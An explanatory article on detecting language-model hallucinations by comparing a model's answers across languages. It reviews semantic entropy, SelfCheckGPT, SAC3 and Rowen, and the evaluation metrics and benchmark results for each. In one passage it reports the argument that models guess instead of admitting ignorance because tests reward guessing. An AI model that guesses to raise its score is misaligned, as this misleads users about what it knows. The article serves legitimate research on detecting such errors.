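# Cross-lingual answer disagreement as a signal for detecting hallucination

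## Hallucinations and detection by repeated questioning

Cross-lingual disagreement occurs when a large language model's answers to the same question in different languages differ in meaning. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered the question "What is the capital of Irion County?" The correct answer for this Texas county is Mertzon, which the model gave in English and German. It answered "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Harbor Beach" in Bengali.

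A detector built on such disagreement would take the answer the user received, for example in Hindi, ask the model the same question in English, and compare the meanings of the two answers. The county has only one capital, so "Albemarle" and "Mertzon" cannot both be right, and the detector would flag the Hindi answer as suspect. The system could then search for evidence or decline to answer. The comparison does not show which answer is wrong, so if the user had asked in English, checking against Hindi would flag a correct answer. Such detectors extend an older technique of asking a model the same question several times in a single language.

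### Three causes of a wrong answer

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, while *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also counts content that contradicts itself. Wrong answers to factual questions have at least three causes, and repeated questioning detects errors from some causes much better than errors from others.

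A model that lacks a fact may make up an answer, which is a fabrication. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a date that rarely appears in the training text is very hard to reproduce. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training doesn't remove the habit because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's expected score.

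A model can also learn misconceptions and outdated statements from its training text, and it will tend to repeat them consistently. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish these errors from what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. Their method targets only confabulations.

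Finally, a model may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) took questions that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had answered correctly in every trial run, then changed the surrounding prompt. This made 4% to 24% of the answers wrong. One model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt added a request to be factual and precise. A further instruction to be accurate corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but at most about 3% of errors where the model lacked the fact.

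Recall failures now seem to account for most of large models' factual errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage where it originally appeared, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering directly and 11–12% when they could reason first. The Irion County error is also a recall failure, since the Llama model produced "Mertzon" in two other languages.

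### Measuring the spread of repeated answers

Repeated questioning relies on the randomness in how a language model generates text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. The answers should agree in meaning if the model firmly associates the question with one answer, and differ if it is making the answer up.

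Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, ten in the main experiments, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer about the capital of France. Another language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgements. The method then computes the entropy of the groups:

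SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

Here x is the question, the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to x falls into group c. If the model's token probabilities are available, P(c | x) is estimated by adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to one. Otherwise, it is estimated as the share of sampled answers in each group. In the paper's experiments, this simpler version performed about as well.

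Suppose that a model answers "What is the capital of Canada?" ten times, and that five answers mean Toronto, three Ottawa and two Vancouver. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With logarithms to base 2,

SE = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Ten answers that all mean Ottawa would give zero, and so would ten that all mean Toronto. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten answers. Measuring how much the answers vary cannot detect these self-consistent errors, which the model repeats whenever it is asked again.

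The grouping step also produces false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a British satellite television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, Farquhar and colleagues' method put the two dates into separate groups and flagged a correct answer as uncertain.

The approach dates from 2023, when Manakul, Liusie and Gales, in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles and then 20 new versions of each. In the variant that worked best, a language model judged whether each new version supported a given sentence of the original. The more versions failed to support the sentence, the more likely it was judged to be a hallucination. The method needs no outside database or access to the model's internals.

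Later that year, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SAC3* that a model can keep repeating a mistake when the question is always worded the same way. Their model kept answering no to "Is 3691 a prime number?" but correctly answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?" SAC3 therefore rewords the question in several ways, asks both the same model and a second one, and measures how often the new answers conflict with the original. A later method, Rowen, rewords the question by translating it, which changes the wording more drastically.

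How much rewording helps is somewhat uncertain. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded like the source text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in accuracy in any of 104 tests. But SAC3 depends on individual wrong answers changing when the question is reworded, which can happen even if average accuracy stays the same.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, and researchers compare the scores with labels that mark which answers were wrong. They usually summarize the comparison with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing. AUROC covers all thresholds at once, so it doesn't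 determine how high a score must be before the system acts.

Anyone who deploys a detector has to choose that threshold, and precision and recall describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a detector flags 250, of which 150 are wrong, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Precision depends heavily on how often the model errs. This detector flags 75% of wrong answers and 12.5% of right ones. At the same rates, its precision would drop to 24% for a model with only 50 wrong answers in 1,000.

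A system can also withhold the answers that the detector flags, which researchers call abstention. Coverage is the share of questions that it still answers. In the example with 200 wrong answers, coverage falls to 75% and accuracy on the remaining questions rises from 80% to 93%. A stricter threshold generally raises accuracy further but leaves more questions unanswered. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on the 90% of questions with the most confident answers, then on the top 80% and so on, and summarise the results as the area under the resulting curve.

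Calibration error matters when people read a detector's scores as probabilities. Of the answers a detector rates 70% likely to be right, about 70% should be right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of right answers, taken over groups of answers with similar scores. A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. One that rated every right answer at 51% and every wrong answer at 49% would have an AUROC of 1, but its scores would be useless as probabilities.

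### Where these detectors stand

Early results were encouraging. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Zhang and colleagues reached 0.880 and 0.772 on two sets of open questions, which was 0.138 and 0.067 higher than plain repetition. Their yes-or-no tests scored even higher, at 0.994 and 0.970, but one used only prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes, and its wrong answers were synthetic.

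Several benchmarks from 2026 are less favourable to repeated questioning. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 depending on the model, and a version of SelfCheckGPT that tests for contradictions scored between 0.63 and 0.74. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a single answer is under the model's own probabilities, scored higher than both on all four models without repeated sampling. Detectors that read the model's internal activations did best, at 0.78 to 0.82, but few users of commercial models have access to those activations. The benchmark drew only five samples per question, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues used, which may partly explain the lower scores.

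Other tests gave similar results. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT, against 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combines 31 signals. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Agreement among repeated answers scored 0.638, and having the model evaluate its own answer scored 0.688. Semantic entropy tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than incorrect ones, but after a correction for this it had the lowest calibration error of the six.

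Detection performance depends heavily on the choice of questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.884 on trivia and 0.688 on medical questions.

A detector's measured performance also depends on how answers are labelled. Many studies marked an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this word-overlap method and a language-model judge with human judgement on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. People agreed with 40% of the "wrong" labels from word overlap and 74% of those from the language-model judge. When the judge's labels replaced those from word overlap, the average AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on a Mistral model and barely changed on a Llama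 model. Simple statistics on answer length sometimes matched or outperformed semantic entropy.

Repeated questioning in one language usually seems to score between 0.6 and 0.8 on small open models, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. It is unclear how well this result holds for the largest commercial models. A cross-lingual detector should be compared with perplexity as well as plain repetition, because perplexity takes almost no extra computation when the model's probabilities are available.

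### High- and low-resource languages

A high-resource language, such as English or German, has plenty of text in a model's training data, while a low-resource language has little. Widely spoken languages can still be low-resource, and Datta and colleagues classify Bengali and Urdu this way.

The same team asked four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters about capitals, countries and official languages. Average accuracy was 9% to 35% lower in German than in English, depending on the type of question, and 49% to 66% lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One likely reason is that the models split text in these scripts into more tokens, each of which appeared less often in training. The scoring method also caused some of the drop, since the researchers accepted an answer only if it contained the exact spelling of the reference answer. That rule agreed with human judgement in more than 95% of English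 cases and more than 88% of cases in the other languages, a difference too small to explain a loss of about half the accuracy or more.

Detection performance fell much less than accuracy. On the questions about capitals, accuracy in Urdu was 66% lower than in English, while the AUROC of a detector trained on the models' internal activations was only 11% lower. The performance of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy also generally fell less than accuracy, although both scored below the activation-based detectors in every language. A user who asks in Urdu can therefore get some warning from methods that use only Urdu, and a check in English is worth adding only if it improves on that warning.

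## Why disagreement between languages could indicate an error

A second language can improve on repeated questioning only if disagreement between languages tends to go along with error. The argument that it does rests on four premises:

1. The question has exactly one right answer.
2. Translation of the question and answer matching (deciding whether two answers mean the same) preserve meaning.
3. A model that knows a fact can state it in either language.
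4. A model that does not know a fact guesses differently in different languages.

The premises about the question and its translation are enough to prove that some answer is wrong, and the same would be true if two encyclopedias disagreed. Without the premises about knowing and guessing, which are claims about language models, a disagreement gives no reason to think that the model made its answer up.

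### Proving that some answer is wrong

The user asks a question in the source language, and the system checks the model's answer by asking again in the comparison language. If the question has one right answer, two correct responses must mean the same thing, so if the responses differ in meaning, at least one is wrong. This reasoning doesn't require a reference answer, so it applies even to questions that nobody has looked up.

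Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the general form of this reasoning in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a relation between inputs guarantees a relation between their true answers, and a model's outputs violate the second relation, then the model is wrong on at least one of the inputs. In chess, for example, rotating a board without pawns or castling rights does not change who is winning, and neither does swapping the two players' positions. Yet Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's chance of winning by as much as 69% after one of these transformations, which means at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

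As in the Irion County example, the proof does not show which answer is wrong. A system could favour the English answer because the model is usually more accurate in English, but that information does not come from the disagreement itself and may not hold for the question at hand.

Both premises can fail. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2024) points out that medical guidelines differ between countries, so a question about treatment may have one right answer in Poland and another in the United States. Translators also make mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found "Tuesday" translated as "Thursday" in a human-translated mathematics test. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that always hold, so that every violation is a real mistake. A cross-lingual check can't meet that standard, so its flags are better treated as evidence of an error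 than as proof.

### From a wrong answer to a missing fact

*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) compares a language model to a colleague fluent in French and English, who should give the same answer in both languages when asked whether a statement is true. If models behaved this way, a model that had learned the capital of Irion County would name it in every language, and a disagreement would show that it had not. *Rowen* (2024) relies on this inference when it treats inconsistent answers across languages as a sign that the model is uncertain about the relevant facts, and then retrieves outside evidence.

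The same passage in *Rowen* starts from the finding that multilingual models do not always learn the same knowledge in each language. This suggests a different explanation, which is that a model may recall a fact in one language but not in another. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tries to overcome this kind of access failure by having models reason in other languages. The Llama model's answer of "Albemarle" was such a failure. A flag would still help the user who asked in Hindi, although the model could have supplied the fact without a search.

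Ignorance, for its part, shows up as disagreement only if the model's guesses differ. Suppose that a model without the fact picks answer i with probability pᵢ in the source language and qᵢ in the comparison language, and that the two picks are independent. The chance that they agree is

P(agreement) = Σ pᵢqᵢ

If a model guesses a birthday from 365 equally likely dates, the probability that its answers in two languages agree by chance is 1/365. The three different wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3 are consistent with this, though all three came from questions in English. The probability of chance agreement rises to 20% with five equally likely options and 50% on a yes-or-no question. Agreement can also be likely on an open question if the model favours one wrong answer. If it gives that answer with probability 0.7 in each language, the two answers will agree at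 least 49% of the time, however many alternatives exist.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model guessing differently in different languages. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to compare the annual premiums for two kinds of life insurance policy worth $15,000. In English, Spanish and Chinese alike, it multiplied the premium rates per $1,000 by 15 and chose the nearest option. But the answer depended on a table of rates, and the model assumed different rates in each language, so it chose three different options, all wrong.

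### Five possible outcomes

A pair of answers has five possible outcomes, and Grzybowski and colleagues counted how often each occurred on Polish licensing exams for doctors and dentists, which the examination centre's experts had translated into English. Each question had five options, one of them correct, and the researchers instructed the model to choose the most probable option if it was unsure. The table gives the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with Polish as the source language and English as the comparison language.

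| Polish answer | English answer | Effect of the check | Dental exam | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right answer passes | 66.06% | 85.88% |
| Right | Wrong | False alarm | 7.83% | 4.07% |
| Wrong | Right | Error caught | 6.45% | 2.81% |
| Wrong | Wrong, different | Error caught | 4.35% | 0.91% |
| Wrong | Wrong, same | Error missed | 15.31% | 6.33% |

On the dental exam, GPT-4o answered 26% of the Polish questions wrongly. Its English answer differed from its Polish one on 41% of those questions and on 11% of the questions it had answered correctly in Polish. Disagreement was therefore 3.9 times as likely when the Polish answer was wrong as when it was right, and 58% of disagreements involved a wrong Polish answer. Disagreement separated right from wrong better on the medical exam, where the ratio was 8.2, but only 48% of disagreements there involved a wrong Polish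 answer because GPT-4o made fewer errors.

Disagreement is symmetrical, so swapping the user's language with the comparison language flags the same questions, but it changes how many of the flagged answers are wrong. If the user had asked the dental questions in English, 65% of the flagged answers would have been wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate in Polish on these exams, so always using the English answer would have lowered accuracy.

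The check missed more errors than it caught. When GPT-4o was wrong in both languages, it chose the same wrong option 78% of the time on the dental exam and 87% on the medical exam. Two independent, evenly spread guesses among four wrong options would match 25% of the time. Multiple-choice exams make such matches more likely, because each question offers only a few wrong answers and some are more tempting than others. Even so, these results count against the premise that guesses differ between languages. Grzybowski and colleagues interpret the shared errors as strong evidence that knowledge transfers between languages. They also suggest that comparing language versions could help identify answers in which a model has low confidence, and the ratios of 3.9 and 8.2 give that suggestion some support.

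Agreement between languages doesn't by itself prove that an answer is right. A program that answered "Paris" to every question in every language would pass the check each time. Agreement can still raise the odds that an answer is right, but the size of the increase has to be measured. On the dental exam, GPT-4o's Polish answers were right 74% of the time overall and 81% of the time when the English answer agreed.

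Shared errors also occur in newer models. Sun and colleagues gave reasoning questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and compared each model's English answers with its Chinese and its Spanish answers. Of 11,401 pairs in which the two answers agreed, 225 (about 2%) were wrong. This understates the problem because the analysis left out questions that the model had not answered correctly in at least two of the seven languages tested. One omitted question was whether the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office is "a European political agency". The dataset's answer is yes, but Claude Opus 4.6 said no in all seven languages because it took the phrase to mean an institution of the European Union or a similar body. That reading is defensible, so the question is as much at fault as the model.

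When the answers agree, a system can still compare the reasoning behind them. Sun and colleagues ranked the agreeing pairs by how closely their visible steps matched, and the least similar quarter contained 44% of the shared errors, versus 25% expected by chance. Only about 3.5% of the pairs in that quarter would be wrong, so the ranking can guide a human reviewer but is too imprecise to use as a detector. Much of the effect also came from question difficulty, since hard questions produced both more varied reasoning and more errors.

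### How much a flag is worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in the source language, and 300 are wrong. Its answers in the comparison language differ from 80% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. A check that flags every disagreement would then flag 240 wrong answers and 175 right ones, so 58% of the 415 flagged answers would be wrong. Now suppose the model is much weaker in the comparison language. It makes more mistakes there, so its answers differ from 90% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones.

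| | Stronger comparison language | Weaker comparison language |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 300 | 240 | 270 |
| Right answers flagged, of 700 | 175 | 350 |
| Total flags | 415 | 620 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 58% | 44% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 60 of 585 (10%) | 30 of 380 (8%) |

The weaker language catches 30 more errors but also raises 175 more false alarms, so a flag from it is weaker evidence of an error. Choosing a language only by the share of errors caught would favor the weaker one. The likelihood ratio accounts for false alarms by dividing the share of wrong answers flagged by the share of right answers flagged. It is 80/25 = 3.2 for the stronger language and 90/50 = 1.8 for the weaker one. In the extreme case, the model cannot answer questions in the comparison language, and its answers there never match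 the originals. The check then catches every error because it flags every answer, but the ratio is 1 and a flag doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

The ratio also shows how a flag should change the estimate that an answer is wrong:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Here the odds that an answer is wrong are 300 to 700 before the flag, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 3.2 gives odds of 1.37, or a probability of 58%. If 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same flag would raise the probability to 26%. A more accurate model therefore needs a check with a higher likelihood ratio to reach the same probability.

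The better comparison language depends on what the system does with a flag. If the system declines to answer flagged questions, it answers 585 questions with 90% accuracy using the stronger language, and 380 with 92% accuracy using the weaker one. Most users would probably consider two percentage points of accuracy too little to justify losing 205 answers. If a flag only triggers a search that uses few resources, and a missed error would do serious harm, the weaker language's extra false alarms may be acceptable.

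Some disagreement would occur even without a change of language, because the model samples its answers at random. *From Form(s) to Meaning* therefore also asks the model the same English question twice and reports how often the two answers agree. If disagreement between two English answers gives a likelihood ratio of 3 for error, and disagreement after translation gives 3.2, translating the question adds little evidence beyond repeating it in English.

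### Consistency and correctness

Like repeated questioning, a cross-lingual check measures whether answers are consistent, but the user wants to know whether they are correct. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) examined how much consistency and correctness diverge in English. The study tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, varying the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as shuffling the answer options. Different versions of a prompt produced similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. The researchers call this prompt multiplicity.

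They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt for a single question lead to the same answer. They count the model's behaviour on a question as consistent if self-consistency is at least 0.8.

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both answered about 35% correctly, and each model's accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts. Yet Llama2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama3 on 31%. This measure, called ambiguity, is strict because it counts a question if even one answer among 20 versions deviates, but the same rule applied to both models. Llama3's errors were more often stable, so any method that looks for changing answers would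 miss more of them.

The consistency of errors also depended on the type of question. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that invite common misconceptions, and most errors on it were consistent. For example, when asked who was the first person to refuse to give up her seat on a bus to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept answering Rosa Parks, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Asking in another language may not expose such an error, because the popular story could easily dominate the training text in that language too. On Med-HALT, a much larger share of the errors changed with the prompt, and many of those involved numbers. Asking in another language is more likely to expose errors like these.

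Ganesh and colleagues then examined four detection scores, including perplexity and a test in which the model evaluates whether its chosen answer is correct. For each of the 16 models, they averaged each score separately for right and wrong answers, then checked whether the two averages differed systematically across models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. Four scores on three benchmarks gave 12 comparisons of each kind. The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was significant at the 5% level in 11 of them, and the difference between right and wrong answers in 6.

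They conclude that detectors respond to consistency and not to correctness, which is too strong because half of the tests for correctness were also significant. None of the four scores separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where most errors were consistent, but three of the four did on Med-HALT. Consistency seems to be a useful proxy for correctness when models guess, but a poor one when they have learned something false. The study did not test semantic entropy or any cross-lingual method, and all of its models are now old.

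### Coherence and accuracy in six languages

Even so, consistency would be a promising signal if consistent models were generally more accurate. Campese and Lauriola tested this in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, a study from the University of Trento and Amazon. They took 1,000 factual questions, half from SimpleQA and half from PopQA-TP, and had three large models reword each one in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. This produced 54 versions of each question, nine per language. The main results use the 18 versions from one of the models.

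Eleven open models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters answered the questions, and another language model graded the answers. To measure coherence, Campese and Lauriola converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity between answers to different versions of the same question.

Coherence was only loosely correlated with accuracy, at 0.644 for English questions and 0.393 over all six languages, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters was the most accurate model at 41.3%, but its coherence was 46.1, lower than the 49.1 of the 80-billion-parameter version, which was 35.1% accurate. The least accurate model, Apertus with 8 billion parameters, answered only 21.5% of the questions correctly but had a coherence of 45.4, nearly the same as the most accurate model's.

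The coherence scores need caution, especially across languages. In every model, coherence over all six languages together was lower than the average of the scores within each language. This could mean that models change their answers more when the language changes, but the same answer in Chinese and English may also receive less similar embeddings than two English answers do. Sun and colleagues used the same embedding model, LaBSE, and found that its average similarity for unrelated sentences ranged from 0.157 to 0.381 depending on the language pair. They rescaled the scores for each pair to correct for this, a step that Campese and Lauriola do not describe. Rewording also introduced some noise. About 7% of the Chinese and Japanese versions failed an automatic check of their meaning, including one in which a river's course had become an academic course.

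Eleven models are also a small sample for estimating a correlation. A detector depends on whether an individual inconsistent answer is likely to be wrong, and that link could be strong even if the correlation between models' averages is weak. Finally, the prompt included an instruction never to reply "Unknown", so a model that lacked a fact had to guess. A model that could decline might give inconsistent answers less often because it would guess less.

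## Comparing answers given in several languages

Two published systems use disagreement between languages to decide how to handle individual answers. An early version of Rowen, from 2024, asks a question in English and Chinese and searches the web when the answers differ. MKA, from 2025, asks the question in six languages and declines to answer when the replies are too dissimilar. Both systems raised some benchmark scores, but these gains don't directly measure how well disagreement detects errors, because Rowen also repairs the answers it flags and MKA replaces the original answer with a new one.

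### How Rowen works

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, designed Rowen to avoid unnecessary searches. A system that searches for every question sometimes picks up irrelevant text and turns a right answer into a wrong one, so Rowen searches only when the model seems unsure. The main experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. For a question in English, the system takes six steps:

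1. The model reasons through the question and gives a short first answer. The prompt tells it to check the question's assumptions before answering.
2. The model writes six rewordings of the question, with a high randomness setting so that they vary.
3. It answers each rewording in English, this time with randomness at its minimum.
4. It translates the six rewordings into Chinese and answers each translation in Chinese.
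5. For each rewording, the model judges whether the English answer and the Chinese answer mean the same.
6. Rowen averages the six judgements. If the average is at or above a threshold, the first answer stands. If it is lower, the system runs a Google search for each rewording, and the model corrects its first answer using the results.

The average in the last step is the consistency score:

Z = (1/k) Σ C(Pⱼ, Qⱼ)

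Here k is the number of rewordings, Pⱼ is the j-th English rewording with its answer, and Qⱼ is the Chinese translation with its answer. C is 1 if the two answers mean the same and 0 if they don't. With six pairs and the best threshold, 0.6, Rowen searches when at least three pairs disagree, since four matching pairs give a score of 0.67 and three give 0.5.

The formula omits the first answer, which is the one the user would receive. If the first answer to the Irion County question were "Albemarle" and all twelve later answers were "Mertzon", the score would be 1 and Rowen would keep "Albemarle". The formula also never compares the English answers with one another, so six different English answers would still score 1 if each matched its Chinese partner. Comparing answers only within pairs isolates the effect of the language, since the wording stays the same within each pair, but it ignores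 evidence that a practical detector could use.

Ding and colleagues also built a version that replaces the Chinese answers with English answers from a second model, Qwen-Max. A third version uses both checks and adds their scores, after multiplying the second-model score by a weight. A weight of 1 worked best.

### What Rowen's scores measure

The researchers tested Rowen on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that a small fine-tuned OpenAI model judged truthful, and the StrategyQA score is accuracy.

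| System | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 47.92 | 61.40 |
| Multi-agent debate | 50.83 | 65.73 |
| LUQ | 55.08 | 71.00 |
| Rowen, second-model check | 56.29 | 72.40 |
| Rowen, language check | 57.39 | 74.00 |
| Rowen, both checks | 59.34 | 75.60 |

Ding and colleagues report that Rowen beat the strongest earlier method on TruthfulQA by 16.74%, but this is its relative gain over multi-agent debate (59.34 vs. 50.83), in which several copies of a model discuss their answers over several rounds. LUQ, which estimates uncertainty from repeated samples, scored higher than debate in the same table, at 55.08. Rowen's gain over LUQ is 7.7%, or 4.3 percentage points.

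LUQ is also the more informative comparison, because it comes close to testing whether changing the language improves on repetition alone. The language check alone scored 2.3 points higher than LUQ on TruthfulQA and 3 points higher on StrategyQA. Three points on 500 questions is 15 questions, and some of that difference could be chance. The researchers also chose the threshold, the number of rewordings and the weight of the second model by their effect on TruthfulQA scores, which probably makes the results on that benchmark slightly better than they would be on new questions.

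All these scores combine detection with repair, so they depend on how much searching helped as well as on whether the detector flagged the right answers. The closest measure of detection alone is the detection accuracy of the version with both checks, which was 59.0% on TruthfulQA and 73.0% on StrategyQA. GPT-3.5 alone was wrong on 52% of TruthfulQA questions, so flagging every answer would have been about 52% accurate. On StrategyQA it was right 61% of the time, so flagging nothing would have been about 61% accurate. Rowen's detector beat these trivial rules by about 7 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on StrategyQA.

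A rough estimate of hits and false alarms is possible, because Ding and colleagues also give the share of questions for which the combined version searched, 23% on TruthfulQA and 20% on StrategyQA. If e is the share of first answers that are wrong, f the share flagged and a the detection accuracy, then the share that is both wrong and flagged is

t = (a + e + f − 1) / 2

The paper gives no separate score for the first answers, so the estimate is based on the assumption that they were as accurate as those of GPT-3.5 alone.

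| | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 33% | 41% |
| Right answers flagged | 12% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.6 | 6.0 |

By this estimate, the detector missed well over half of the errors on both benchmarks, but its flags were still informative. The ratios are sensitive to the assumed accuracy of the first answers. If those answers were four points more accurate than those of GPT-3.5 alone, the ratios would fall to about 2.0 and 4.2.

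There is some reason to think they were more accurate, at least on StrategyQA. Rowen raised accuracy there by 14.2 points, but the flagged errors in the estimate make up only 15.8% of the questions. To account for the whole gain, the search would have had to correct nine in ten of those errors without making any right answer wrong. It seems more likely that some of the gain came from the opening prompt, which includes an instruction to reason and check facts, and had nothing to do with Chinese.

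### The contribution of the second language

To compare detectors more directly, Ding and colleagues kept the search-and-repair step and replaced the part that decides when to search. SAC3, the method that rewords questions within one language, searched on 20.8% of TruthfulQA questions and scored 52.22. Rowen with both checks searched about as often, on 23.0%, and scored 59.34. On StrategyQA, Rowen searched on fewer questions than SAC3 (20.0% against 24.5%) and scored higher (75.6 against 67.0). A combination of SelfCheckGPT variants searched on half of the TruthfulQA questions but scored only 53.10.

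Rowen's searches therefore seem to have been better targeted. But this comparison includes only the version with both checks, so the advantage could come from checking against Qwen-Max as much as from checking in Chinese. The language check alone also scored higher than SAC3 on TruthfulQA, at 57.39, but Ding and colleagues don't report how often it searched, so it could have scored higher by triggering more searches without being better at finding errors.

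The version with only the language check did slightly better than the one with only the second model on all four question sets in the paper. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions with short answers, the language-check version matched the reference answer exactly 38.1% and 66.5% of the time, compared with 37.4% and 65.0% for the second-model version. Using both checks raised the figures to 40.0% and 69.0%, so they seem to catch partly different errors. However, the ranking depends on the second model. The second-model version scored 52.50 on TruthfulQA with Qwen-Turbo, compared with 56.29 with the stronger Qwen-Max. An even stronger model might well have done better than the language check.

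The choice of comparison language mattered even more:

| Comparison language | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|
| German | 50.55 |
| French | 52.26 |
| Chinese | 57.39 |

With German or French, Rowen scored below LUQ, which reached 55.08. Rowen's advantage over sampling therefore depended on Chinese. Ding and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance, arguing that English and German share more references and associations than English and Chinese do. That could be right, but three languages are too few to establish it. A simpler possibility is that Chinese answers differ from English ones more often for any reason, including mistranslation, and so trigger more searches. Without the search rate for each language, the scores don't show whether Rowen detects hallucinations better with Chinese or just searches more often.

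Comparing only the English and Chinese answers to the original question, without rewordings, scored 55.34 on TruthfulQA and 72.00 on StrategyQA. On each benchmark, this achieved about four fifths of the full language check's gain over GPT-3.5 alone. Increasing the rewordings from four to six helped noticeably, but going beyond six made little difference.

Using a single pair is attractive because the full procedure requires many model calls. Ding and colleagues report six calls per question for the language check on TruthfulQA and five on StrategyQA, roughly the same as for multi-agent debate. But with six rewordings, separate calls would total 21 before any search: one for the first answer, one for the rewordings, one to translate them all, six for English answers, six for Chinese answers and six for comparisons. The reported six matches the number of stages, and the paper recommends running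 the calls within a stage in parallel, so the count seems to reflect how long a user waits. The total computation would be several times higher, unless the model handled all six rewordings in a single prompt at every stage.

The reported numbers of searches may also be inconsistent. If each rewording gets one query, searching on 23% of TruthfulQA questions would average 1.4 queries per question, close to the reported 1.5. The same calculation gives 1.2 for StrategyQA, but the paper reports 0.5.

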